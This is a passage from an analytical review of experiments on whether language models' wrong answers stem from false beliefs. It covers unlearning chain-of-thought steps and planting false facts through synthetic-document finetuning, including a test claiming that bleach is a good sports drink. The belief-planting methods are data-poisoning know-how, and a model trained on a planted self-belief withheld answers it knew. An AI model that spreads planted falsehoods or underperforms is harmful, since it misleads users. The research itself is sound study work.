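| OpenBookQA, Pythia | 83.1 / 88.2 | 83.3 / 92.0 | 90.4 / 92.0 |
| OpenBookQA, RedPajama | 85.8 / 86.4 | 80.1 / 89.0 | 93.3 / 94.5 |

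Unlearning the FBBS explanations corrected 86.6 to 93.5% of the earlier errors. This is limited evidence for the hypothesis, because the models had just trained on the right answers to the same questions. The answer-only method corrected nearly as many errors in most cases, and more in one (OLMo on HotpotQA, 92.6% against 86.6%). The training-data method always corrected at least 80%, even though it suppressed sentences from a pool of correct facts. For the gyrfalcon question, it had identified the sentence about deserts containing little food. A method can evidently correct most of the errors it trains on without finding a false premise behind them.

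After unlearning the explanations, the models still correctly answered 89.4 to 96.1% of the questions they had answered correctly before. They had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, so losing even a small percentage of them meant many new errors. On SciQ, OLMo corrected about 460 errors and made about 390 new ones. On HotpotQA, it corrected about 4,200 and made about 2,500. If the training had removed only false premises, we would expect far fewer new errors. Niwa and colleagues say that the training reorganises the whole belief space, but it could also have disturbed the models in ways that have little to do with beliefs.

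### Errors on new questions

Accuracy on questions outside the training set is a better test, because the models could not have learned those answers in training. The test sets had about 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2,000 from SciQ and 1,000 from OpenBookQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Questions and model | Unmodified | Answer-only | Training-data | FBBS explanations | Gain over unmodified |
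|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, OLMo | 42.9 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 | 3.3 |
| HotpotQA, Pythia | 34.3 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA, RedPajama | 36.5 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| SciQ, OLMo | 68.9 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| SciQ, Pythia | 57.3 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 2.9 |
| SciQ, RedPajama | 48.6 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 52.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenBookQA, OLMo | 71.7 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 3.7 |
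| OpenBookQA, Pythia | 63.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA, RedPajama | 64.5 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

The headline gain of "up to 9.6 points" is the difference between OLMo's 75.4% on OpenBookQA and the 65.8% it scored with the answer-only method. But answer-only training made every model worse, in this case by 5.9 points, so the gain over the unmodified model was 3.7 points. Across the nine comparisons, the gain over the unmodified model was between 2.0 and 4.2 points, a net reduction in errors of 3 to 13%.

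This improvement is probably real. A gain of 2.5 points on 1,000 questions could be partly luck, but all nine changes were positive. Random disturbance is also unlikely to explain the gains on HotpotQA, where the models had to write their own answers and a random change would hardly ever turn a wrong answer into the right one.

It's less clear that the gain came from removing false beliefs, because the training both suppressed wrong answers and their explanations and strengthened right answers and their explanations. Learning from good explanations may be enough to improve a model. Niwa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations make learning more efficient, though they apply it to unlearning. They report no results for suppression or strengthening alone. If strengthening the true explanations alone gave the same 3 points, the experiment would provide no evidence about spurious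 beliefs.

They also report no control in which the model unlearns irrelevant text. The training-data method comes closest, but it changed accuracy on new questions by between −3.9 and +0.3 points. So suppressing an arbitrary sentence while strengthening a relevant one isn't enough to produce the gain. But that method differs from theirs in both what it suppresses and what it strengthens. As they point out, it suppresses valid information that the model may need for other questions. It also strengthens evidence sentences instead of explanations that lead directly to the right answer.

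The choice of test questions makes the gain harder to interpret. The training set contained the questions whose wording and answer both appeared in the models' original training text, and the test set came from the rest. This probably explains much of the difference between OLMo's 93.1% on the HotpotQA training questions and its 42.9% on the test questions. Many of the test errors may be due to missing information, which removing a false belief wouldn't supply.

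Niwa and colleagues also compared FBBS with three other ways of generating the explanations, which were searching with only the forward score, searching with only the backward score, and asking a model to explain the answer. FBBS gave the highest overall accuracy on both the training and the test questions from HotpotQA. Asking a model for an explanation sometimes corrected more of the earlier errors, but it did worse overall, which they attribute to overfitting.

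The comparison shows that the content of the explanations matters. But each method generated both the explanations to strengthen and the ones to suppress, so FBBS may have done better because it generated better explanations of the right answers. Swapping one set at a time would settle this, for example by having a model unlearn FBBS's spurious explanations while learning true explanations from another method.

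### Unlearning one reasoning step

A test that removes a single proposition without strengthening another in its place avoids most of these difficulties. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) proposed such a test in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues later examined it. The test measures parametric faithfulness, or whether a chain of thought reflects what is in the model's parameters. Deleting a sentence from the text isn't enough to test this, because the model may still have the same information stored in its parameters.

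The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, then again after writing a chain of thought. If the two answers agree, the researchers split the chain into sentences and train a fresh copy of the model to unlearn one of them. They target only that sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers), so that the model doesn't lose its general ability to write reasoning. They also change only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network that earlier work identified as storing facts. They then check whether the altered copy gives a different direct answer.

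Plain gradient ascent can ruin a model because it keeps pushing after the text has become improbable. Tutek and colleagues used a gentler variant called negative preference optimization (NPO). Let *r* be the text's current probability divided by its original probability. NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β),

where β is a small positive constant. This factor is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the text becomes improbable. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on four sentences from other chains.

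The efficacy of each intervention is the proportional fall in the probability of the unlearned sentence, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.06 is an efficacy of 40%. Its specificity is the share of 20 other questions to which the model still gives the same answer. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%, and average specificity from 94.8% to 99.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

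Unlearning at least one step changed the answer for 22 to 71% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. Of the individual steps, 8 to 32% changed the answer when unlearned. Tutek and colleagues regard the question percentages as lower bounds, because a model may reach the same answer in more than one way. If it believes both that swallows are fish and that all animals near water have gills, losing one belief won't change its answer that swallows have gills. The unlearning may also have failed to remove some of the information.

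There is a problem in the other direction too. Each chain has about eight steps, so each question gives the model about eight chances to change its answer. Llama 3 8B's average specificity was about 97.5%, meaning that unlearning one sentence changed about 2.5% of its answers to *other* questions. If the original answer were no more sensitive than those, the chance that at least one of eight interventions would change it is

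1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18%.

This estimate is rough because the interventions aren't really independent and some answers are much easier to change than others. But it suggests that even when specificity seems almost perfect, many answers can change for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning.

Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and the share of changed answers, and took it as evidence that the chains were generally faithful. But we would expect this correlation even if the chains were unfaithful, because a stronger intervention does more damage of every kind. When they tuned the training strength for Llama 3 8B on 30 StrategyQA questions (yes-or-no questions that need several facts), stronger training raised the share of changed answers from 33% to 97% but also reduced specificity from 95% to 60%.

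People also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much unlearning the step lowered the answer's probability. Leaving out steps whose unlearning made the answer more probable raised the correlation to 0.27. Random disturbance would weaken any correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, these low correlations suggest that "swallows are fish" could read like a good reason for a wrong answer without being its cause.

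The published rates for this test combine right and wrong answers, so a changed answer might mean that the model lost a true proposition it had been using correctly. The results support the idea that models' direct answers depend on propositions we can find in their written reasoning, but they don't measure how often *false* propositions cause errors.

### Irrelevant sentences and shuffled words

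As a control, Mitsuhashi and colleagues had the models unlearn irrelevant sentences, which measures this disturbance directly. In a second control, the models unlearned the real step with its words shuffled. Shuffling "swallows are fish" keeps the association between the words but mostly destroys the claim. This table gives the percentage of questions on which each Llama model's answer changed, averaged over four question sets.

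| Model size | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| 8 billion | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 70 billion | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the 22.1% figure for irrelevant sentences is close to the rough estimate of 18% from specificity. Unlearning the irrelevant sentences lowered the probability of the real steps only 11% as much as unlearning those steps directly did, so its effect didn't come from accidentally removing the real steps.

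Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract one figure from the other, which leaves 14.2 points for the content of the step. Subtraction slightly understates its effect, because some answers would have changed for both reasons. Suppose that disturbance changes an answer with probability *d*, and that losing the content changes it independently with probability *c*. Then the share of changed answers is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*).

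With *d* = 0.221 and an uncorrected total of 0.363, *c* is about 0.18, only about half the total. So the model's answer seems to depend on the step's content for roughly one question in six, which is good evidence that some answers rely on a proposition from the chain of thought.

The results for shuffled words slightly favour the belief account over the association account. If answers depended only on associations between words, unlearning the shuffled words should have had about as much effect as unlearning the real step. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect was only slightly larger than that of unlearning an irrelevant sentence, and 11.6 points smaller than that of unlearning the real step. However, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues note, a model may be able to infer the original claim from the shuffled words, in which case unlearning them also removes some of the claim.

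The controls may also overcorrect. Gradient ascent makes larger updates for words to which the model assigns low probability, and an irrelevant or scrambled sentence contains many such words. A control sentence could therefore disturb the model more than the real step does, and subtracting its effect would remove too much. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences may change the parameters more than others of similar length.

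In the 70-billion-parameter model, the content of the steps made almost no difference. The gap between real steps and irrelevant sentences was 1.9 points on average, and on StrategyQA the irrelevant sentences changed more answers than the real steps (29.7% against 25.0%). Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to the same answer. If so, there may often be no single false proposition whose removal would correct an error. But they reused the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rate without tuning it for the larger model, so the method may have worked less well there.

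Tutek and colleagues had offered further evidence that unlearning affects the model deeply. After unlearning, the model's new chain of thought supported a different answer in 67 to 94% of cases. But they counted only cases where the model had already changed its answer both with and without a chain of thought, so most of the new chains could hardly have supported the old answer. Unlearning irrelevant sentences also changes the written reasoning. Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured the word overlap between the old and new chains on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 0.45 after it unlearned a real step and 0.56 after it unlearned an irrelevant one.

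### Agreement with other tests

Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning test to chains of thought that never mentioned the hint that had changed the answer. In every setting, at least half of the eligible chains from Llama 3.2 3B passed. This result is hard to interpret without a control, since irrelevant sentences changed nearly half of that model's answers in the experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues. Gemma's chains passed the unlearning test less often than those from Llama 3.2 3B, but its answers changed more often when three dots replaced the whole chain.

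Replacing the chain tests contextual faithfulness, or whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how contextual faithfulness relates to parametric faithfulness. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to write chains like the highest-scoring ones. Then they measured whether its scores on other tests improved. They ran this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about science and logic.

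Training for the unlearning test improved scores on contextual tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training for a contextual test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. Scores on the different contextual tests were less consistent with each other. For example, models that learned to write chains in which an inserted mistake changes the answer often did worse on a test that requires the answer to stay the same when the chain is paraphrased.

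This suggests that the unlearning test measures something real about a chain of thought, because merely disrupting the model wouldn't obviously improve the contextual scores. But the effects were small. On the science questions, even the most effective contextual training added only about 4 percentage points to the share of steps whose unlearning changed the answer. The score also has no control for unlearning irrelevant sentences, so some steps may count partly because unlearning them disrupts the model. Sun and colleagues don't claim to validate the tests, since nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to compare them with.

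They add that the method is unreliable for arithmetic. A model uses the same numbers and operators in many problems, so suppressing them in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations.

### When the model rephrases what it unlearned

A model may also keep a belief after unlearning a sentence that expresses it. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when one sentence becomes less probable, others become more probable. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the probability moves to rephrasings of the same content.

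A simplified example shows why. Suppose the model gives each possible continuation a raw score, and turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the target has probability *p*, one step of gradient ascent lowers its score by η(1 − *p*), where η sets the size of the step. It *raises* the score of every other option *j* by η*p*ⱼ, in proportion to that option's own probability. With invented probabilities for what follows "Swallows are", and η = 2, training against "fish" gives:

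| Continuation | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.19 |
| a kind of fish | 0.30 | +0.6 | 0.55 |
| birds | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0.05 | +0.1 | 0.06 |

The probability of the exact wording has fallen by more than 60%, which would count as high efficacy. But the two continuations in which swallows are fish still have a combined probability of 0.74, down from 0.80. In a real network, the options share parameters, so training against one can also lower the probability of its rephrasings. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the rephrasings become more or less likely.

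Li and colleagues measured the probability of the original answer in models trained to forget facts about particular people. One question asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in, and the original answer was a full sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." Plain gradient ascent failed differently. When asked about the professions of someone's parents, the model just repeated the word "always".

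Early in training, gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probability of the likeliest alternative answers, which were also the closest in meaning to the original. With gradient ascent, this stopped when the model broke down, but with NPO it continued. *ReLearn* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the second most likely token takes over before the probability spreads to random ones. It adds that if one token is far more likely than the rest, suppressing it moves the probability to random tokens straight away. Suppressing a firmly held false belief might therefore leave the model with no sensible answer in its place.

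This matters for both unlearning experiments. Tutek and colleagues used NPO and measured efficacy by the probability of the original wording. If an answer didn't change, the model might still have retained the proposition in a different wording. Rephrasing therefore makes the test miss propositions the model used, while disturbance makes it count propositions the model didn't use. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

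Niwa and colleagues used gradient ascent. Their models didn't break down, perhaps because the training also strengthened correct answers. But OLMo might have unlearned the sentence about gyrfalcons in the Middle East and still placed them in Arabia. The researchers could have checked for this by running FBBS again on the remaining errors to see whether it returned the same claims in different words.

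Li and colleagues propose training against the model's own most probable answers as well as the original sentence. They call these answers "model beliefs", which is looser than the usual meaning, since a model can assign a high probability to a sentence without affirming it. For an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 5% of the data, their method scored 0.60 on a measure combining forgetting with preserved abilities, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for a model retrained without that data.

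### An experiment to isolate a spurious belief

Researchers could combine these methods to test the hypothesis more directly. They would start with questions that a model consistently answers wrongly and use FBBS to suggest a false proposition behind each error. After discarding any proposition that merely restates the answer, they would ask the model about the rest in fresh conversations, using several wordings, and keep only those it affirms more confidently than the true alternative. This would establish that the model holds the remaining propositions and that they are false before anyone tests whether the model uses them.

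The model would then unlearn the proposition and its likely rephrasings. The training text should not contain the original question or either answer, and the training should not strengthen the model's belief in the truth. If training against "swallows are fish" in an article about birds changes the answer to a separate question about gills, the training can't have taught the model that answer directly.

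Other copies of the model would unlearn control sentences. The researchers would adjust the training so that each control disturbs answers to unrelated questions about as much as the real proposition does. For the swallow example, the comparisons might be:

| What the model unlearns | What a corrected answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Swallows are fish" and its rephrasings | The false belief, or one of the causes below |
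| "Some fish eat swallows" | An association between swallows and fish |
| "Swallows never migrate" | A general disturbance of what the model stores about swallows |
| "Copper does not conduct electricity" | A disturbance of the whole model |

"Some fish eat swallows" controls for association better than shuffled words do, because it is an ordinary sentence that links the same animals without classifying one as the other.

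The relevant measure is the share of errors that become *right* answers. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks randomly among the other three will be right a third of the time. On a yes-or-no question, any change of answer corrects the error, so the controls are even more important. If removing the false proposition corrected 30% of the errors and the most effective control corrected 18%, false beliefs would explain at least some of the 12-point difference.

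Further questions could test whether the training removed only the belief that swallows are fish. If it did, the model should now answer no when asked whether swallows have scales, but still answer yes when asked whether trout have gills and whether swallows *would* have gills if they were fish. If it answered no to the last question, the training would have damaged the inference as well as the premise.

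If the answer didn't change, the model may still have used the belief, since it might have had another way of reaching the same wrong answer. The researchers could look for one by running FBBS again on the altered model, and then removing both propositions together. But removing each extra proposition takes more training, which disturbs the model more, so every combination would need its own controls.

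## Whether training on a falsehood makes a model answer wrongly

Researchers can choose a falsehood, train a model on it and check which answers change. They know where the proposition came from and that it is false, and they can compare the model with a copy that wasn't trained on it. In an unlearning experiment, by contrast, they start from an error and work back to a proposition that may have caused it.

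### Misconceptions in ordinary text

Models also pick up falsehoods that no one deliberately trained into them. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as we would expect if the false answers came from the training text, since larger models imitate that text better. But a model that repeats a superstition may only be predicting what people tend to write after such a question, so these errors alone don't show that it holds the false proposition.

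Small models still do poorly on these questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested three recent models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer on a multiple-choice version. The models answered between 52 and 65% correctly, but they had been given extra training for another purpose, and the scores aren't comparable with those from 2021. For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from Sathyanathan and colleagues, who found that reasoning models failed to reject 15 to 21% of false claims in neutral questions.

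### A proposition that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that models can form implicit beliefs by combining pieces of their training text. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No training document named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning.

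This is evidence that training can leave a model with a conclusion it never read. However, the conclusion was correct, and many consistent measurements supported it. An inference from "swallows fly as if swimming" to "swallows are fish" has much weaker support. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models, and Niwa and colleagues' models had only about 7 billion parameters. So implicit beliefs are possible, but this doesn't show that models often draw false conclusions from true sentences.

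### Planting a false fact

The most thorough test of what a known falsehood does to a model is the work by Slocum and colleagues, who planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how plausible a model would find them beforehand:

| Grade | Example of a planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
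| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then tried three ways to make the model accept it. The simplest was to prompt the model with the most effective of 20 persuasive sets of instructions written by Claude. Another was to edit the model directly with AlphaEdit, which changes the parameters that link a subject to a property, for example by replacing 350 °F with 450 °F as the best temperature for baking cakes.

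The remaining method was synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues had described earlier in 2025. A language model plans many kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises documents that all treat the falsehood as true. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to produce the tag. Without the web texts and the tag, the model tended to bring up the planted subject in unrelated conversations.

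### Following the cake

One falsehood planted in models is that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (232 °C), when the usual temperature is about 350 °F (177 °C). This falsehood would explain very few errors if a model repeated it only when asked for the temperature. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how much a planted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

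One part of belief depth is generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. For the cake, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe. They also asked about temperature-related safety procedures in commercial bakeries, without stating the temperature. Another task was to roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. In a published example of such an estimate, the trained model reasons from 450 °F.

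Robustness is whether the model sticks to the planted fact under pressure. The researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The last part, internal representation, is whether the model's activations for the planted fact resemble those for true statements. The researchers measured this with linear probes.

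Slocum and colleagues plot the detailed rates for each method as charts, and the overall pattern was:

| Measure | Prompt | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Usually used the false fact, less so if egregious | Mostly failed | Usually used the false fact, less so if egregious |
| Robustness | Often abandoned it | Mostly failed | Usually kept it, except for some egregious facts |
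| Ordinary truth probe | Usually read it as true, except if egregious | Performed poorly | Usually read it as true, except if egregious |

Direct editing was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence claims, and the method works best on short ones.

The rates also exclude answers that Claude found ambiguous when judging whether each fitted the false fact or the true one. If 60 of 100 answers were ambiguous and 32 of the other 40 fitted the falsehood, the reported rate would be 80%, although only 32% of all answers fitted it. For events after the training data ended, even the unmodified model often favoured the false version, because the true events were surprising.

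### Pressure and probes

One planted falsehood was that voters in Kansas approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In reality, about 59% voted against it. When the researchers warned the model that it had been trained on something false and told it to rely on common sense and first principles, the document-trained version still said that the amendment passed, while the prompted version gave the correct result. When they asked the document-trained version to find the error in a text containing the false result, it made a confused objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

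This is good evidence that training on documents can override a true memory. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a model reasons carefully, because nobody can work out the result of a referendum by reasoning alone.

The claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F allows a slightly better test, since a model might know many recipes that contradict it. In one example, Qwen3 32B mentioned that 350 °F is common advice but settled on 450 °F. Across six planted facts, letting this model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to its answers, and it changed its answer while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe.

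They also tried to build probes that could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained each probe on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five before it. Catching a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes seem to have relied partly on features related to what is normal or unsurprising, and the synthetic documents describe their facts as surprising much more often than web text does.

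If most natural spurious beliefs are plausible, as seems likely, an investigator can't rely on a probe to distinguish them from the model's true beliefs.

### Inference or recall?

Each planted fact came with a whole story, and the synthetic documents spelled out many of its consequences. When a model made an error only distantly related to the planted fact in the tests of generality, it might have learned that error from a document that already contained it, rather than drawing a new conclusion from the false premise.

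When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with the same number of paraphrases of the basic story, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on related ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents are also more likely to cover the subjects of the later questions, so the model may have recalled the answers rather than inferred them. Researchers could test this by removing, for example, every training document about oven upkeep and then asking the model about maintenance costs.

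A published set of estimates shows how hard it is to tell whether a model used a falsehood it was trained on. The falsehood was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, as a Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. The researchers asked each version of the model to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance.

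| Version | Programmes | Students in each | Tuition | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| Prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| Direct editing | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The document-trained and prompted versions both referred to the false theory, but the edited version did not use it. The prompted version's estimate is almost the same as the edited version's, so a model can evidently mention a false proposition without its final answer depending on it. A judge who looks for signs of the false fact could still count both the prompted and document-trained versions as believing it. The document-trained version's estimate is much higher, mainly because it assumed larger programmes and later added $12.7 million for research partnerships. The false theory might have led it to expect more demand for such courses,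 but the difference could also be chance, since there is only one estimate from each version. We would need to compare the averages of many estimates.

The oven code is a clearer case. If the unmodified model sets the default to 350 °F and the trained one sets it to 450 °F, the falsehood it was trained on almost certainly caused the difference.

### Believing and pretending

A model can also pass tests for a false belief because it was told to pretend. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a LessWrong post, describes a partial replication of the earlier work on synthetic documents, using the false claim that honey spoils quickly. When prompted only to pretend that the claim was true, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of the original measures of belief. These were two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a task in which the model reasons about the true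 and false versions before choosing one.

The post accepts that these measures work well enough for ordinary models if nobody has told them to pretend. But it points out that a method for planting beliefs might itself act as an implicit instruction to pretend.

Slocum and colleagues' robustness tests partly address this worry. Their pretending model also did well on open and multiple-choice questions, but its agreement with the falsehood fell sharply when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When acting on the falsehood would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned it much more often than the document-trained model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and false events dated before the training cutoff.

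The post also describes an earlier, similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. No version of the model often advised users to drink it, though the pretending version did so most, about 20% of the time. The main guess in the post is that the document-trained version had too little training, on 10,000 documents rather than 40,000. A commenter suspects that some documents contradicted the claim. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether synthetic documents instil beliefs.

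In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues added a warning to every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. When they instead trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, it did not adopt the falsehoods once they removed the instruction. So a model can apparently absorb a falsehood even from text marked as unreliable. A web page that repeats a myth at length under a heading that calls it false might likewise strengthen a model's belief in it, although this experiment did not test ordinary debunking articles.

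### A law that the model uses and rejects

The true law of gravity and the planted one are

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*² and *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*³.

If the distance *r* doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the true law but to an eighth under the planted one, so a worked physics problem shows which law the model used. The planted law affected the trained model's answers to such problems, and even its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. However, the model still rejected the law when asked to criticise a text.

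The request to criticise the text may have helped, since it implies that the text contains an error. But the Kansas model received the same kind of request and still missed the false result. The results probably differed because the inverse-square law appears throughout the original training text, and the new documents didn't erase it.

This result makes it hard to give a single answer about what the model believes. We know that the false law causes wrong answers to physics problems, because the answers changed when researchers trained the model on it. In that sense, it is a clear spurious belief. But an investigator who tested for the belief by asking the model to criticise a text would conclude that the model didn't hold it, and would rule out the actual cause of the errors.

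The view that the truth is stored but unused is also correct about this model, which has the inverse-square law available but doesn't apply it to the problems. As the sceptic would expect, no single belief about gravity causes all of its answers. The result also suggests changing the test for whether a model holds a proposition, so that the questions resemble the task in which the error occurred without repeating it. If a model gets a mechanics problem wrong, other mechanics problems would be a better test than asking it to find mistakes.

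Context also strongly affects true beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often gave up the planted fact. But when the search returned the false account, the unmodified model moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount for most kinds of fact. So whether a model gives up a belief after a search doesn't tell us if the belief is a shallow planted one or a genuine one.

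### Learning a belief from reactions to a late bus

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can acquire a belief from text that rarely states it, unlike Slocum and colleagues' documents, which stated the false fact repeatedly. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that one core belief about oneself shapes many of a person's reactions. They chose six such beliefs, in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

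For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. Wu and colleagues then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on these reactions, making a separate version of each model for each belief.

The test used 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next, the trained belief's share of choices rose from 16.7%, which is chance, to between 31 and 41%. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift.

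Wu and colleagues found the effect most relevant to wrong answers when they added "I don't know" as an option to the TruthfulQA questions. They compared the versions trained on the "incapable" and "capable" reactions, using only questions that both versions answered correctly without the extra option. The table gives the average probability of choosing "I don't know".

| Model | "Incapable" version (%) | "Capable" version (%) | Ratio |
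|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Without the extra option, the two versions' accuracy differed by only about 2 points, so the "incapable" version hadn't lost the knowledge. It also hadn't just copied the phrase "I don't know" from its training. That phrase occurred in 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies and 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" training had a smaller effect on this test.

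The model plausibly learned the proposition "I am incapable" and acted on it. This would be a spurious belief that makes a model withhold correct answers, because "I can't answer this" is false for questions it can answer. However, the table compares two trained versions, so part of each ratio may come from the "capable" version becoming more willing to answer.

Training had little consistent effect on ordinary factual accuracy. On a separate set of factual questions, the negative versions scored between 5.5 points lower and 2.5 points higher than their positive counterparts, with the largest losses in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on questions about social situations fell more, by 4 to 18 points. But it fell for all three pairs of beliefs, so a generally gloomy outlook would explain the drop as well as any particular belief about oneself.

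Another result counts against the belief reading. Training may make some replies more likely in any situation, so Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something." This reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from about 22 points to 6, and the remaining shift was not specific to the trained belief. A person who felt incapable would presumably react more strongly to a failed exam than to a late bus, but the models did not. Much of what they learned seems to have been a general preference for talking in a certain way. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and the effect on "I don't know" shows that such a pattern can matter even if the model holds no clear proposition about itself.

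### From planted errors to natural ones

These experiments show that a false proposition can change a model's answers to questions that don't mention it. This removes the possible objection that models store facts too separately for one falsehood to cause errors elsewhere, which would have counted against Niwa and colleagues' hypothesis. The experiments don't measure how often natural errors arise this way.

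Let *B* stand for the model having a relevant false belief, and *E* for a wrong answer. Planting a falsehood tells us roughly how likely an error is *given* the belief, but to explain natural errors we need the reverse:

*P*(*B* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *B*) · *P*(*B*) / *P*(*E*).

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly, and that a relevant false belief leads to an error 80% of the time. If the model has such a belief for 2% of the questions, false beliefs are present in 8% of its errors. If it has one for 20% of the questions, they are present in 80% of its errors. The planting experiments fit both cases equally well, because the researchers chose which false beliefs to give the model.

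The training was also unusually intense. Planted beliefs typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 consistent documents on one subject. Few natural mistakes about deep-sea trenches or desert animals can appear in that many documents, and ordinary text about a misconception usually includes corrections. But plausible falsehoods were easier to plant. On most measures, the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false option explained around 60% of the variation in how well planting worked. A misconception that already fits a model's training data might therefore need much less repetition than the inverse-cube law did.

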